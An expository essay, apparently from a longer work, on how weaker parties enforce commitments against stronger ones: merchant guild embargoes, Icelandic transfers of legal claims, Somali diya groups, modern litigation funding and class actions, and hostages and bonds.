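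In the example, cheating everyone gains the city 0.10 and the embargo costs it 0.20. The condition can be rearranged as δ ≥ c/τ, which is two-thirds here. This is the threshold for the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the cheater gets nothing after cooperation ends. The condition also sets a minimum toll, τ ≥ c/δ, or 12.5%. Merchants who bargained the toll down to 12% would lose their protection, because the city would have too little income at stake. A weaker party's threat to leave therefore works only if the stronger party profits enough from the relationship.

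| What the city does | Who stays away afterwards | Saving to the city | Cost to the city | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats 100 merchants | The 100 victims | 0.010 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Cheats 10 merchants | The 10 victims and 40 friends | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Cheats 100 merchants, and the guild finds out | All 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.200 | No |
| Cheats all 1,000 | All 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.200 | No |
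| Cheats all 1,000 | All at first, but traders return up to 667 | 0.100 | 0.022 | Yes |

### Merchants who break the embargo

The last row of the table shows the weak point of any boycott. In the simplest version of the model, nobody breaks the embargo because merchants expect the city to cheat anyone who trades there during it. The city would cheat them, since it expects no further trade whatever it does. Greif and colleagues found this implausible, because a city desperate for trade would do better to welcome the few merchants who came.

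An embargo could also persuade the merchants who weren't robbed that they were safe. Merchants are scarce during an embargo, so the city values each one's trade enough that his own threat to leave protects him. Each also earns more, since the average merchant in the example trades a third more in a market of 667 merchants than in a market of a thousand. Robbing some merchants therefore makes the city's promises to the others more believable and gives them less reason to join the victims' boycott.

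If the city cheats every merchant and traders then come back until there are 667, it saves 0.10 and loses about 0.02 from the embargo. This assumes that the 667 are newcomers or victims who forgive the city. The city needs neither if it cheats only 333 merchants and keeps the rest. It then saves 0.033 and loses 0.022.

Guilds took strong measures to stop members from trading with an embargoed city. In 1284, after Norwegians pillaged a German ship, a group of German towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. During an embargo on the Russian city of Novgorod, the penalty for smuggling was death and the loss of the goods. The Flemish regulations of 1240 barred a merchant who defied the guild from selling, lodging, eating or shipping his wool with the others, and fined anyone who ignored the ban five shillings.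 The fine mattered because shunning a merchant cost his business partners money, and without it they could have quietly kept dealing with him.

According to Greif, privileges at home often did more than force to keep merchants from breaking an embargo. A local guild usually had exclusive rights in its own town, such as a monopoly over retail trade or exemption from tolls, and it could exclude a disobedient member from them. If a merchant could earn 30 by breaking an embargo but would forfeit a place in the guild worth 50, he complied.

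Genoa enforced its embargoes strictly enough to investigate a merchant who had travelled through an embargoed city because he was ill. In 1343, during Genoa's embargo on Tabriz in Persia, Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China and took the shortest route home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to answer for this before the board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to take that route and he had carried no merchandise.

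### Bruges, Tabriz and North Africa

German merchants confronted the city of Bruges in Flanders three times over eighty years, and their organisation bound its members more tightly each time. In 1252 they obtained trading privileges there through their local office, the Kontor, which any German merchant in the city could join. Bruges repeatedly violated the privileges. In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg, and after two years of negotiation Bruges signed a new agreement. It then ignored its terms with the Germans but respected the rights of other foreigners, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards. Greif argues that Bruges could do this because the Kontor could bind only the merchants present in the city, and others could have come from Germany during an embargo and taken the business.

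The German towns gained the power to make their own merchants observe an embargo in 1284, when merchants from Bremen refused to join the embargo on Norway and the other towns shut them out of every German Kontor (trading post). The Germans left Bruges again in 1307, this time without other merchants, and by 1309 the city had agreed to respect their charters. Trade in Flanders grew for the next fifty years.

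The third conflict began around 1350, when Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for losses in the war between England and France. By then the trading towns had formed a league, the Hansa, whose assembly took control of the Kontor in 1356. The Hansa declared an embargo in 1358 and threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to divide the league by offering privileges to individual towns. Cologne, a member, refused the offer, although Kampen, which was outside the league, accepted. Bruges came to terms in 1360, and this time the parties wrote out the privileges in great detail to rule out one-sided interpretations.

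This sequence fits the model well. The widest boycott, in 1280, produced an agreement, but Bruges then singled out the group least able to repeat the boycott. The narrower boycott of 1307 produced an agreement that lasted. A coalition therefore protects its members only to the extent that it can make each of them comply with the next boycott. However, several other things changed in those decades, and Greif relies heavily on one historian of the Hansa, Philippe Dollinger. Three episodes cannot show how Bruges would have treated a looser organisation after 1307.

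Tabriz is a less encouraging case. In 1340 its ruler confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa declared an embargo. Four years later the ruler's ambassadors promised to repay everything and to treat the Genoese well, so Genoa lifted the embargo and its merchants hurried back. Attackers then robbed them and killed many, and the losses came to 200,000 lire. When a later ruler invited the Genoese and Venetians to return, he could not offer the guarantees they wanted, and they thought it unsafe to rely on a promise alone.

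The embargo got the ruler to negotiate but not to keep the bargain. In the model's terms, his discount factor may have been too low, or the immediate gain too large. He may also have been unable to control the attackers, in which case no threat against him would have worked. The Genoese could have asked for the money before they went back. Instead, they accepted a promise and gave up the embargo before receiving anything in return.

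Greif also cites Genoese trade with North Africa, which had never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160. In 1161 Genoa and the local ruler signed a fifteen-year agreement to protect Genoese property, and trade rose to 1,057 lire a year and stayed at that higher level. The agreement also reduced the 10% customs fee, but only by 2%, a small saving for merchants who expected an average gain of over 26% on goods that reached North Africa. Greif concludes that trade grew because the agreement made merchants' property more secure.

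That inference is reasonable, though comparing one trade before and after one date cannot rule out other causes. The case is weaker evidence for the power of guilds. Greif notes that this agreement was self-enforcing because Genoa and the ruler were political allies, so the ruler had a reason to keep his word that did not depend on the merchants being ready to leave together. The case mainly shows how much trade a believable promise could bring.

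A clearer example of merchants forcing a ruler to back down comes from Sicily. Around 1050, its Muslim ruler charged the Maghribis, a group of Jewish traders, a 10% tariff where Islamic law allowed 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the extra charge. The tariff fell on all of them equally, so each had a reason to join in. They also had another market close by, so they lost less from the boycott than he did.

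### Compensation as a substitute for coercion

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) argue in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that guilds may not have needed to punish embargo-breakers. They point out that medieval merchants usually boycotted a ruler after he refused to pay for their losses, and returned once he paid or promised to. In 1407, for example, the English government negotiated compensation for Hanseatic merchants whom English pirates had robbed, to avoid an embargo that would have closed the continent to English cloth. An embargo that ends on payment gives the ruler a way to recover all his trade. Embargo-breakers can offer him only part of it, so they become less valuable to him and have less reason to trust him.

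In the example, suppose the guild demands 0.125, payable one period after the city cheats everyone. At a discount factor of 0.8 this is worth 0.10 at the time of the cheating, which cancels the city's saving. When the payment falls due, the city prefers to pay, because the full trade that resumes is worth 0.25.

If 667 outsiders arrive during the embargo and the city protects them forever, its income from them is worth 0.222. The city can instead cheat them at once, which brings in 0.133, then pay the guild in the next period to get its full trade back. The restored trade is worth 0.20 and the payment 0.10, so the city gains another 0.10, for a total of 0.233. The city therefore prefers to cheat the outsiders, and they stay away because they can work this out.

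The guild's demand must fall within a narrow range. If it asks for more than about 0.139, the city would do better to keep the outsiders and let the guild go. If it asks for less than 0.125, the city would gain from cheating even if it compensated its victims afterwards. A weak coalition should therefore ask for enough to cancel the gain from the breach and not much more, at least when the stronger party can find replacements.

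The argument shows how an embargo could hold without coercion, but the Hansa used patrol ships and expulsions to enforce its embargoes. Its members may not have trusted every merchant to follow the reasoning, or may have doubted that a ruler would pay. The ruler of Tabriz promised repayment and then failed to protect the merchants who believed him.

Von der Fehr and Harbord also question whether the city would have profited from cheating a few merchants. In the original model, a city that cheats 100 of its thousand merchants saves a tenth of its protection budget, but the last hundred merchants add only a hundredth to the value of trade. If the cost of protecting them is instead proportional to the trade they add, the city saves 0.001 by cheating them and loses 0.002 when they leave. Separate boycotts then deter cheating under the same condition as a full embargo, so the guild is unnecessary.

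Greif's conclusion holds again if the ruler seizes goods, because he gains as much from taking the thousandth merchant's cargo as from taking the first's. The ruler of Tabriz seized goods, whereas the English government in 1407 had failed to stop pirates. The case for a guild is therefore stronger when a ruler might rob merchants than when he might fail to protect them.

### Rival guilds and the price of unity

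Dessí and Ogilvie (2003) raise a harder challenge in *Social Capital and Collusion*. They argue from historical evidence that most merchant guilds were local associations that never took part in foreign trade and whose main privilege was a monopoly at home. The minority with branches abroad depended on backing from their own rulers. Barcelona's guild kept its privileges in Tunis and Alexandria between 1250 and 1264 because King James I supported it with diplomacy and military threats.

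They also argue that guilds made trade less safe. Guilds from different cities fought each other in foreign ports, and local guilds attacked foreigners who competed with them. Greif's own examples include Constantinople, where Pisans attacked the Genoese quarter in 1162 and Venetians destroyed it in 1171, so a Genoese merchant might well have feared the Venetians more than the ruler.

Rivalry among foreign merchant guilds made joint boycotts rare. Most large trading centres had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, and a ruler could mistreat one while staying on good terms with the rest. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137 after its ruler had confiscated their goods, the Genoese and Venetians went on trading there. When the Venetians boycotted Alexandria and Beirut in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, merchants from smaller trading nations kept trade going. Smuggling weakened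 even the Hansa's embargo on Bruges in 1358, and some of the smugglers came from Hansa towns.

Dessí and Ogilvie accept that a partial boycott by a large guild could still have some effect, especially if the guild's home town exported something buyers could not easily replace. This helps explain which boycotts worked. Norway depended on German grain, and a famine forced it to make amends, whereas the Sicilian ruler could buy from Genoa and Venice what Pisa withheld. A weak coalition has to bring in rival sellers unless it controls a necessity.

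There is a separate dispute over why rulers supported guilds. In Dessí and Ogilvie's model, a ruler cannot tell whether local merchants have had a good or bad year. Suppose taxes could raise 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and both are equally likely. A dishonest tax collector can report a bad year every time, hand over 40 and keep or share the rest. He is also too poor to buy the right to collect the taxes. The merchants together have more capital, so the ruler can ask their guild for 30 in advance and 40 afterwards. The ruler then gets 70 a year, the average he would raise if he knew how each year had gone. In return, he grants the guild a monopoly over local trade, which lets it recover the money from customers and excluded competitors.

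Greif replies to the older view of guilds as cartels by asking why a powerful ruler would help foreign merchants organise against him. Rulers let these merchants hold assemblies and courts, elect consuls and serve on juries in trials of merchants, even when the merchants could not have forced them to. He argues that rulers gained from the trade that a believable promise attracted. A cartel would also have shrunk trade, and he finds that trade grew after guilds obtained their rights. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that rulers gained from guilds in other ways, including loans and military help, and that nobody has shown that guarantees made to guilds kept merchants safer than guarantees made to individuals. They are right about the evidence on this last point, because Greif's model predicts that merchants would have been in more danger without guilds, but he did not observe this.

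The model partly supports the critics. A guild can hold trade at the efficient volume only if it controls who may join, because otherwise merchants keep arriving after the market is full. Von der Fehr and Harbord consider a guild with that control. In the example, each merchant earns more when there are fewer of them, so the members would want to admit as few as possible. They cannot go below 667, because the city could then safely invite outsiders. They would therefore stop at 667, the volume that separate boycotts already protect, and the guild would not increase trade. It might agree to expand if the city offered lower tolls in return.

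Merchant guilds varied in how open they were to new members. Any German merchant abroad could join a Kontor, and some English guilds accepted people from outside the town for a fee. Dessí and Ogilvie list guilds that required a vote of existing members, charged prohibitive fees to craftsmen, or set conditions of sex, religion and property. Greif agrees that the Hansa, once established, crushed competing traders to protect its own position.

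Both accounts may be true of the same guild. A merchant obeyed an embargo partly because he could lose a profitable monopoly, and that monopoly came at his neighbours' expense. Organisers of any coalition of weak parties face a similar trade-off. Benefits reserved for members hold the coalition together, but they leave outsiders worse off and give members a reason to keep excluding them.

### Shared norms and experiments

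Some groups restrain a strong individual without a guild or any formal office. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in the 1990s that egalitarian foraging bands stay that way because their members act together against anyone who tries to dominate them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Members begin with criticism and ridicule. If that fails, they may ignore the person's orders, move away, drive the person out or, in extreme cases, kill him.

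Foragers have several advantages over merchants. They live close together, so a breach is hard to hide and word of it spreads without an organisation. They share an idea of what counts as bullying, and each may have a reason to join in because they expect to be the next victim. Most importantly, a few others with weapons can overpower even the strongest hunter. A walled city or a large company with lawyers has a greater advantage over its opponents than any man has over the rest of a small band. Boehm's account therefore supports the claim that people can coordinate against a dominator through norms alone, but it offers little evidence about how well this works when the gap in power is very large.

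Laboratory experiments can vary the gap in power directly. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) studied groups of four in which one player was a stronger punisher than the other three. As in Nikiforakis's earlier experiment on counter-punishment, players paid into a common project and could then pay to cut one another's incomes. Each point of punishment cost the punisher one unit, but a point from the strong player cut the target's income by more than a point from a weak player.

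Nikiforakis and colleagues compared four such unequal arrangements with two in which all four players had the same power. The unequal arrangements differed in how far the strong player outmatched the weak ones. They controlled for the average power in the group. Otherwise, any difference might come from how much punishment was available rather than from who held it.

Inequality among the players could help or hurt enforcement. A single strong player might discipline free riders without waiting for others to share the burden, and everyone would know whose job it was. But a strong player also has less to fear from the rest, and if he holds back his contribution, players who contribute only when others do may follow him. The group then depends on one player's willingness to enforce the rule.

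On average, the unequal groups cooperated and earned as much as the equal ones. The strong players punished more often than the weak ones and finished with higher earnings. It is less certain whether they also contributed less. They did in a 2007 draft of *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, but in the published version strong and weak players contributed similar amounts. In both versions, the strong players kept contributing even though the weak players could punish them only lightly.

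The design left out retaliation, one of the main dangers for a weak enforcer. Bone and colleagues note that players did not learn who had punished them, so a strong player could not strike back at a particular punisher. In Bone's own two-person games, where players could identify each other, weak players sat out 19% of rounds with a strong partner, while strong players sat out only 4% of rounds with a weak one. But with only two players, nobody could join a weak player in sitting out.

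Neither experiment reproduces the merchants' situation, in which the strong player breaks the rule and the others can all refuse to deal with him. Nikiforakis and colleagues found that a group can do well when its strongest member does much of the enforcing, but their results don't show whether the three weak players could have restrained a strong one who was determined to cheat.

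## Passing a claim to someone strong enough to enforce it

A boycott works only if many people will give up trade over someone else's injury. A victim without that support may still find one person strong enough to enforce the claim, who will act for money, for prestige or because of his own quarrel with the wrongdoer. Medieval Icelandic law let victims transfer their claims to such people, which mattered a great deal because no official would enforce a judgment.

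### Judgments without an executive

Settlers, mostly from Norway, began arriving in Iceland around 870, and the country had no king until it submitted to Norway's in the 1260s. Its only public official, the Lawspeaker, recited the laws but could not enforce them. Between 36 and 48 chieftains appointed the judges and sat on the council that made the laws. Every farmer had to follow a chieftain but could switch to another once a year (Neff 1982, *Parties to court actions in Saga Age Iceland, 930-1030 AD*).

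A victim usually began a suit by summoning the wrongdoer to a local spring assembly or to the national one in June. In Friedman's simplified account, the court then awards the victim fifty ounces of silver, and the wrongdoer must pay or be outlawed. According to the University of Göttingen's *Law*, full outlawry lasted for life and lesser outlawry for three years, and the outlaw lost his property under both. Gogłoza (2018) notes in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* that the winner had to carry out the verdict himself or pay someone else to do it.

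The process was less orderly in the sagas, the prose narratives that are the main source for these disputes. Neff finds that outlawry was the only sentence a court imposed in criminal matters. Compensation came from settlements, which a defendant's supporters might offer to spare him outlawry. After one killing, the prosecutors refused the money and insisted on the sentence. She also finds only six cases with evidence that anyone held, or tried to hold, the court that confiscated an outlaw's property. The winner of a judgment therefore had legal permission to use force but had to supply it.

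### What a transfer is worth

Suppose a court awards an old man 50 ounces of silver, and trying to enforce the award costs 10 ounces whether or not it succeeds. If he has a 10% chance of success, he expects to lose 5 ounces (0.1 × 50 − 10), so he does nothing. A strong neighbour with an 80% chance expects to gain 30 ounces (0.8 × 50 − 10). If the old man can transfer the claim to the neighbour, they can share that expected gain.

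| Who pursues the claim | Chance of success | Expected gain from trying | What the wrongdoer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old man | 10% | −5 | 0, because he will not try |
| A strong neighbour | 80% | 30 | 40 |
| The same neighbour, against a chieftain | 15% | −2.5 | 0, because he will not try |

A wrongdoer who gains 20 by robbing the old man profits if the old man keeps the claim, but expects to lose 20 if the neighbour takes it over. How the neighbour and the old man divide the money doesn't affect the wrongdoer, but it matters to the old man, who might get most of the 30 if several neighbours want the claim and almost nothing if only one does. An equal division would give each 15. If the neighbour pays only when he wins, the old man's share of the award would have to be 18.75 ounces to have an expected value of 15.

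The last row shows where the remedy stops working. With these figures, nobody will take the claim for money unless his chance of collecting is better than one in five.

### Who took over claims, and why

Transfers were common in the sagas. Of the 72 suits that Neff analysed most closely, 28 had passed from the person with the first right to prosecute to somebody else, and 17 of these concerned killings. Chieftains took over 14 and legal experts two. Six came from women, who could choose who prosecuted for them but apparently could not appear in court themselves, and five from people whose physical disabilities kept them from prosecuting.

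Transferring a claim seems to have required little more than a handshake, perhaps before witnesses. The victim received the proceeds unless the two had agreed otherwise, and Neff found few agreements to pay the person who took the suit. According to Friedman, one reason to help without payment was that a man gained status by forcing a wrongdoer to compensate someone else. Kinship was another reason. When chieftains prosecuted for others, the sagas often stress the family tie, and Neff found no chieftain who took on a killing suit merely because the victim's side were his followers.

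Victims without well-placed kin could pay heavily for support. Hen-Thorir, a pedlar who had grown rich, asked two chieftains to take his case, but both refused because they did not believe his story. He then gave a chieftain's son half of everything he owned to prosecute it. Aggressors could buy protection too. A farmer called Thord was quarrelling with his neighbour Thormod over a wood, and had to give the chieftain Brodd-Helgi all his property in return for his keep for life. When Thormod began a suit, Brodd-Helgi attacked the party that came to deliver the summons, killing Thormod and several others.

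Transferring a claim could protect it from intimidation. In one case, a father whose son had been killed passed the suit to a chieftain. The killer's employer came to offer the father a private settlement, discovered that he planned to go to court, and killed him. The chieftain then prosecuted for that death too. The transfer only partly solved the problem of retaliation, because it allowed the suit to continue but did not protect the father.

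The person who takes over a claim may also want something other than the money. A rival, Thorir Helgason, had slandered the chieftain Gudmund the Mighty, so Gudmund went looking for cases against Thorir's followers. He took over the claim of a foreign merchant who was about to sail, and gave him gifts worth as much as the property in dispute. Thorir offered a settlement, but Gudmund refused it and had the accused man outlawed. The merchant did very well, but the accused man lost the chance to settle because Gudmund wanted to show that Thorir could not protect his own people.

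### Objections to the Icelandic case

Private enforcement in Iceland led to a great deal of violence. Neff cites a count by the German scholar Andreas Heusler, who found 297 acts of vengeance in the sagas, 104 cases that went to arbitration and 119 court actions. Violence stopped nine of the court actions, the parties settled 60, and the courts decided 50. More than half of these disputes led to vengeance. The true share was probably lower, because storytellers had more reason to remember killings than paid debts.

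In a 1979 article, *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*, Friedman estimated that even during the civil wars of Iceland's last decades of independence, the yearly rate of killings per person was roughly equal to the American murder rate of the 1970s. The estimate is a useful check on the impression of bloodshed the sagas leave, but it counts only deaths, not burned farms or the claims that people were too frightened to bring.

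Friedman (2013) also argues that critics have to show that stateless societies worked worse than similar societies with a state. He compares Iceland with Norway in the tenth and eleventh centuries, and northern Somalia before 1960 with the same region under the state that followed. This is the right kind of comparison to ask for, but he offers these two cases only as "a little evidence", and they cannot separate the effect of having a state from everything else that differed.

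A second objection is that the system let chieftains accumulate power. A chieftain could sell his chieftaincy, give it away or leave it to his heirs. By the early thirteenth century a few families held most chieftaincies and were fighting for control of the country. The historian Jesse Byock argued that chieftains had used other people's lawsuits as a regular source of wealth, especially land. Neff doubts this, at least for the period before 1030. Only three chieftains in the suits she studied received large transfers of property from people seeking help, and men who were not chieftains profited in the same way.

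Concentration could have ruined the system even if lawsuits did not cause it. If one family controls the district, the old man can offer his claim only to that family, and to nobody if one of its members robbed him. Courts gave judgment in nearly half of the suits Neff studied, whereas she quotes another historian's view that they very rarely settled a dispute in the twelfth century.

Gogłoza criticises modern writers who present Iceland as a working free market in law. He accepts that their summary of the legal rules is broadly accurate but says it leaves out most of the population. Around 1100 Iceland had about 4,560 farmers with full rights among some 60,000 people. Labourers could not choose a chieftain and counted as followers of their master's chieftain. Tenants were under pressure to follow their landlord. People could castrate or kill a vagrant without legal liability, and slaves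 had no political rights.

The 4,560 farmers headed households and could prosecute for the people in them, so the law protected more people than just the farmers. But it gave little help to a labourer whose own master had wronged him, because the chieftain he would have turned to was his master's ally.

Five years before Gogłoza's article, Friedman (2013), in *Liberty Matters*, answered critics who said that such societies were not real market orders. He argued that nobody should expect a simple society to have joint-stock companies or futures markets, and that private enforcement, private property and exchange were enough. This is a fair answer to a complaint about how developed the market was, but it does not address Gogłoza's point about how few people could use it freely.

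### Somali groups that form before any wrong occurs

An Icelandic victim had to look for a strong ally after the wrong, when he was in a poor position to bargain. The Somali coalitions avoid this problem because they already exist when a wrong occurs. Under Somali customary law, called xeer, they pay compensation as well as collect it. *Stateless Justice in Somalia* (2023) calls them diya groups, after the word for blood compensation, and says their members take joint responsibility for their security. ICRC's *Spared From The Spear* (2015) puts the formal value of a man's life at 100 camels and a woman's at 50.

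Suppose a group has 200 men who share everything equally. If an outsider kills one of them, each of the others can expect about half a camel in compensation, so the victim's family can get help without searching for a buyer or giving up half its property. If a member kills an outsider, each man owes half a camel.

The same sharing weakens the penalty, because the killer pays only half a camel of the 100 owed for a death. His relatives pay the other 99.5, which gives them a reason to restrain him, but they may fail. KPSRL's *Reforming Somali Xeer* (2024) criticises collective payment for limiting deterrence and reducing what the victim receives, particularly after sexual violence. It adds that the procedure bars women from making decisions and presenting evidence. The European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, notes that compensation goes to the victim's wider group rather than the closest family,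 who may later take revenge. It also finds that clan conflicts tend to recur when nobody enforces the settlement.

Membership helps a weak man only if his group is strong. Xeer consists of agreements between particular groups, and KPSRL reports that their relative power influences the outcome. An armed group can collect large sums. Horn Observer's *Somali clan pays over $100K* describes clan elders handing $56,000 to the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab in territory it controlled. This was the second instalment of $108,000 for two dead fighters. The case does not show what a weaker group would have received for the same deaths, but few could have demanded payment in such conditions.

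### Repeat players and modern transfers

In *Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why a court can favour the strong even if its judges are fair. He distinguished repeat players, such as insurers and landlords, from one-shotters, such as an injured driver or a tenant facing eviction. Repeat players draft the contracts, know the procedure, employ specialists and spread the cost over many cases. They can tolerate some losses and choose which cases to fight, whereas a one-shotter has a single case and usually needs the money. A company that expects one case to set a bad precedent can pay that plaintiff to settle and go to trial against someone with a weaker claim.

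Icelandic chieftains were regularly involved in disputes, so a victim who transferred a claim to one gained the advantages of a repeat player. English common law, by contrast, long forbade outsiders to finance a lawsuit for a share of the proceeds, partly because powerful men had used other people's suits to attack their enemies. Modern law has relaxed that ban, and weak claimants now have several ways to bring in someone stronger.

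| Arrangement | Who bears the cost if the claim fails | Who controls settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency fee: a lawyer works for a share of the award | The lawyer, who loses the time and usually the expenses | The client |
| Class action: one person sues for many with similar claims | Usually the lawyers or a funder | The representative and the lawyers negotiate, and a judge must approve |
| Litigation funding: an investor pays for the suit in return for part of the award | The funder | The client in principle, though the contract may give the funder a say |
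| Reward suit: a private person sues on the state's behalf for a share | The private person and the lawyer, unless the state takes over | Mainly the state |

In countries where the loser pays the winner's legal costs, a claimant may also need insurance or a funder's promise to cover them.

A lawyer who takes a share of the award can still have different interests from the client. Suppose a lawyer takes the old man's claim for a third of whatever it brings in and pays the costs of 10. At trial, with an 80% chance of winning 50, the client expects 26.7 and the lawyer expects 3.3 after costs. If the defendant offers 15 before the lawyer has spent anything, the client would get 10 and the lawyer 5. The lawyer does better by recommending the offer, even though it gives the client less than half of what he expects from a trial. The client may refuse, but he has to rely on the lawyer's opinion of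 the offer.

Class actions make very small claims worth bringing. If a bank overcharges a million customers by 20 each, none of them will sue alone, but together they have a claim for 20 million. Getting the money to them is difficult. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a US Federal Trade Commission study of consumer settlements, found that in the median case 9% of the people who received a notice filed a claim. The average weighted by the number of recipients was 4%. A settlement can still deter a company that must pay the full sum however few people claim, but if unclaimed money goes back to the company, fewer claims mean a weaker deterrent.

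Funders take a large share of settlements. In *Integrity, Fairness and Efficiency* (2018), the Australian Law Reform Commission found that class members received a median of 51% of the settlement in funded cases and 85% in unfunded ones. Members would not necessarily have been better off without a funder, because funders may take the longer and costlier cases. Some of these would never have started without funding, leaving members with nothing.

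A representative can sometimes settle a claim over the funder's objections. In 2016 Walter Merricks, a former financial ombudsman, sued Mastercard for about £14 billion on behalf of some 46 million British consumers. After several rulings had reduced the claim's value, he agreed to settle for £200 million, about 1.4% of the original figure. His funder, Innsworth, objected that this was too little, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal approved the settlement in 2025 and decided how much Innsworth received.

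The American food distributor Sysco had less freedom to settle. The funder Burford Capital had put about $140 million into Sysco's price-fixing claims against meat producers, and it blocked settlements it considered too low. In 2023 Sysco ended the dispute by transferring the claims to a Burford affiliate. A federal court in Minnesota then refused to let the affiliate take Sysco's place, while one in Illinois allowed it. Sysco is a large company with its own lawyers, so a poor claimant would probably find it even harder to settle against a funder's wishes.

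Reward suits can bring in the government as an ally. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue in the government's name. The whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government joins the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. In fiscal year 2024, whistleblowers filed 979 such suits, and suits of this kind produced more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the Department of Justice recovered under the Act.

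Most of the money from these suits has historically come from cases that the government joined. That may be because its resources help win cases, or because it picks the strong ones. The whistleblower provides the information and files the suit, but the state can then settle it over the whistleblower's objection. The arrangement also depends on courts continuing to permit it. Other courts had upheld it, but in September 2024 a federal judge in Florida held it unconstitutional, reasoning that whistleblowers exercise the government's power without being properly appointed.

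Transferring a claim gives a one-shotter money, expertise and the ability to wait, three of the advantages Galanter described, but it helps less with the rules themselves. Galanter pointed out that a company can sacrifice one of its own cases to get a better precedent for the next, while a lawyer for one-shotters cannot do that to a client. The company also writes the contract. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2011, American businesses have generally been able to require customers to arbitrate disputes one at a time, which rules out a class action before anyone has a complaint.

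Buyers and funders also choose claims by how much money they expect to recover. A claim for 100 in unpaid wages that would cost 3,000 to pursue has no buyer, unless the labourer can combine it with other claims or the law makes the employer pay the labourer's legal costs. Some breaches produce no award. If an AI company shortens a safety test it promised to run in full, there may be nobody with the legal right to sue, and so no claim to transfer.

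## Taking hostages, bonds and other security in advance

An employer who wants labourers for his harvest could leave a month's wages with a shopkeeper whom both sides trust. If he then fails to pay a labourer, the shopkeeper pays from the deposit, and the labourer needs no lawyer, funder or boycott. The deposit is a form of security, meaning something of value that a party hands over in advance and loses if it breaks its commitment. With security in place, the stronger party has to act to get its property back, whereas otherwise the victim has to pursue a stronger party that can simply wait.

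Security spares the labourers the cost of a lawsuit and makes the employer bear a loss if he breaks his promise, but it does not stop him from dismissing them in revenge. The parties can also agree that the deposit is forfeited even for a breach that gives nobody a legal claim, such as an AI company shortening a safety test. The labourers should ask for the deposit before the harvest, while the employer still needs them.

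### What makes a good hostage

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson used "hostage" for anything a trading partner puts at risk to make its promise believable. Suppose a supplier must spend 30 on equipment that suits only one customer, and then 50 to make the goods. The customer promises to pay 80. If he later finds the goods are worth only 60 to him, he will cancel, and the supplier will lose the 30. A supplier who foresees this won't buy the equipment.

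Now suppose the customer first hands over 30, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels. If the goods are worth 60 to the customer and the price is 80, he loses 20 by taking them and 30 by cancelling, so he takes them. If they were worth only 40 to him, he would cancel, which would be better overall because making them would cost another 50. A hostage equal to the supplier's unrecoverable cost therefore holds the customer to the deal unless the goods are worth less to him than the remaining cost of making them.

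The hostage creates a new danger, because the supplier may provoke a cancellation to keep the 30. Williamson's remedy was to choose a hostage that the giver values more than the holder does. He wrote that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the plainer one, since her captor will be less tempted to keep her. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, makes the same point about a buyer of rice. The seller may keep a cash deposit and sell the rice to someone else, but he gains nothing by keeping the buyer's eldest son.

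Friedman also describes a king who misjudged a hostage's value as security. During England's twelfth-century civil war, King Stephen attacked Newbury Castle, which a minor baron named John Marshal held for Stephen's rival, Matilda. John offered to surrender if no relieving army came within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. John used the three days to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen spared William, who later became regent of England.

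Stephen seems to have overestimated what William was worth to his father. He also did not want to carry out his threat, and doing so would no longer gain him anything. If John knew this, he risked little by cheating, and his answer may have been a bluff from a man who loved his son. The story comes from a biography of William written decades after the siege, so nobody can now tell whether John was bluffing. Friedman suggests that John might have kept his word if Stephen had been the sort of man to carry out a threat even when it served no purpose.

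Money avoids both of Stephen's problems, because the holder knows its value and will gladly keep it. The holder's eagerness to keep it also makes a cash deposit dangerous to the party that hands it over.

A security can also fail because the wrong person stands to lose it. In a Norse myth that Friedman retells, the gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir, who agrees only if the god Tyr puts his right hand in the wolf's mouth as a guarantee that they will free him. They leave him tied up, and Tyr loses the hand. Friedman says Fenrir underestimated how badly the gods wanted him bound. It probably also mattered that all the gods gained from the breach but only Tyr was harmed. A company's managers may likewise gain from a breach without bearing the loss if the deposit belongs to the shareholders.

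### How large a bond has to be

Let G be what the stronger party gains from a breach, and B the size of the bond. After a real breach the party loses the bond with probability p, which is less than 1 because some breaches go undiscovered or unproved. It may also lose the bond after honest conduct, through a mistake or a false accusation, and the probability of this is q. A breach is then worth G − pB to the party, while honest conduct is worth −qB. The bond deters a breach if

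(p − q)B ≥ G.

With G = 100, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the bond must be at least 100/0.45, or about 222. An honest party then expects to lose 0.05 × 222, or about 11. It will agree to the bond only if it values the deal at more than this expected loss plus the cost of tying up the money.

| Chance of losing the bond after a breach (p) | Chance of losing it after honest conduct (q) | Smallest bond that deters | Expected loss of an honest party |
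|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 222 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 444 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 118 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 143 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | – |

The required bond depends on the difference between p and q, while the honest party's expected loss depends on their ratio. Halving both probabilities therefore doubles the bond but leaves the expected loss at 11. When p and q are equal, no bond works, because a party is as likely to lose the money by being honest as by cheating.

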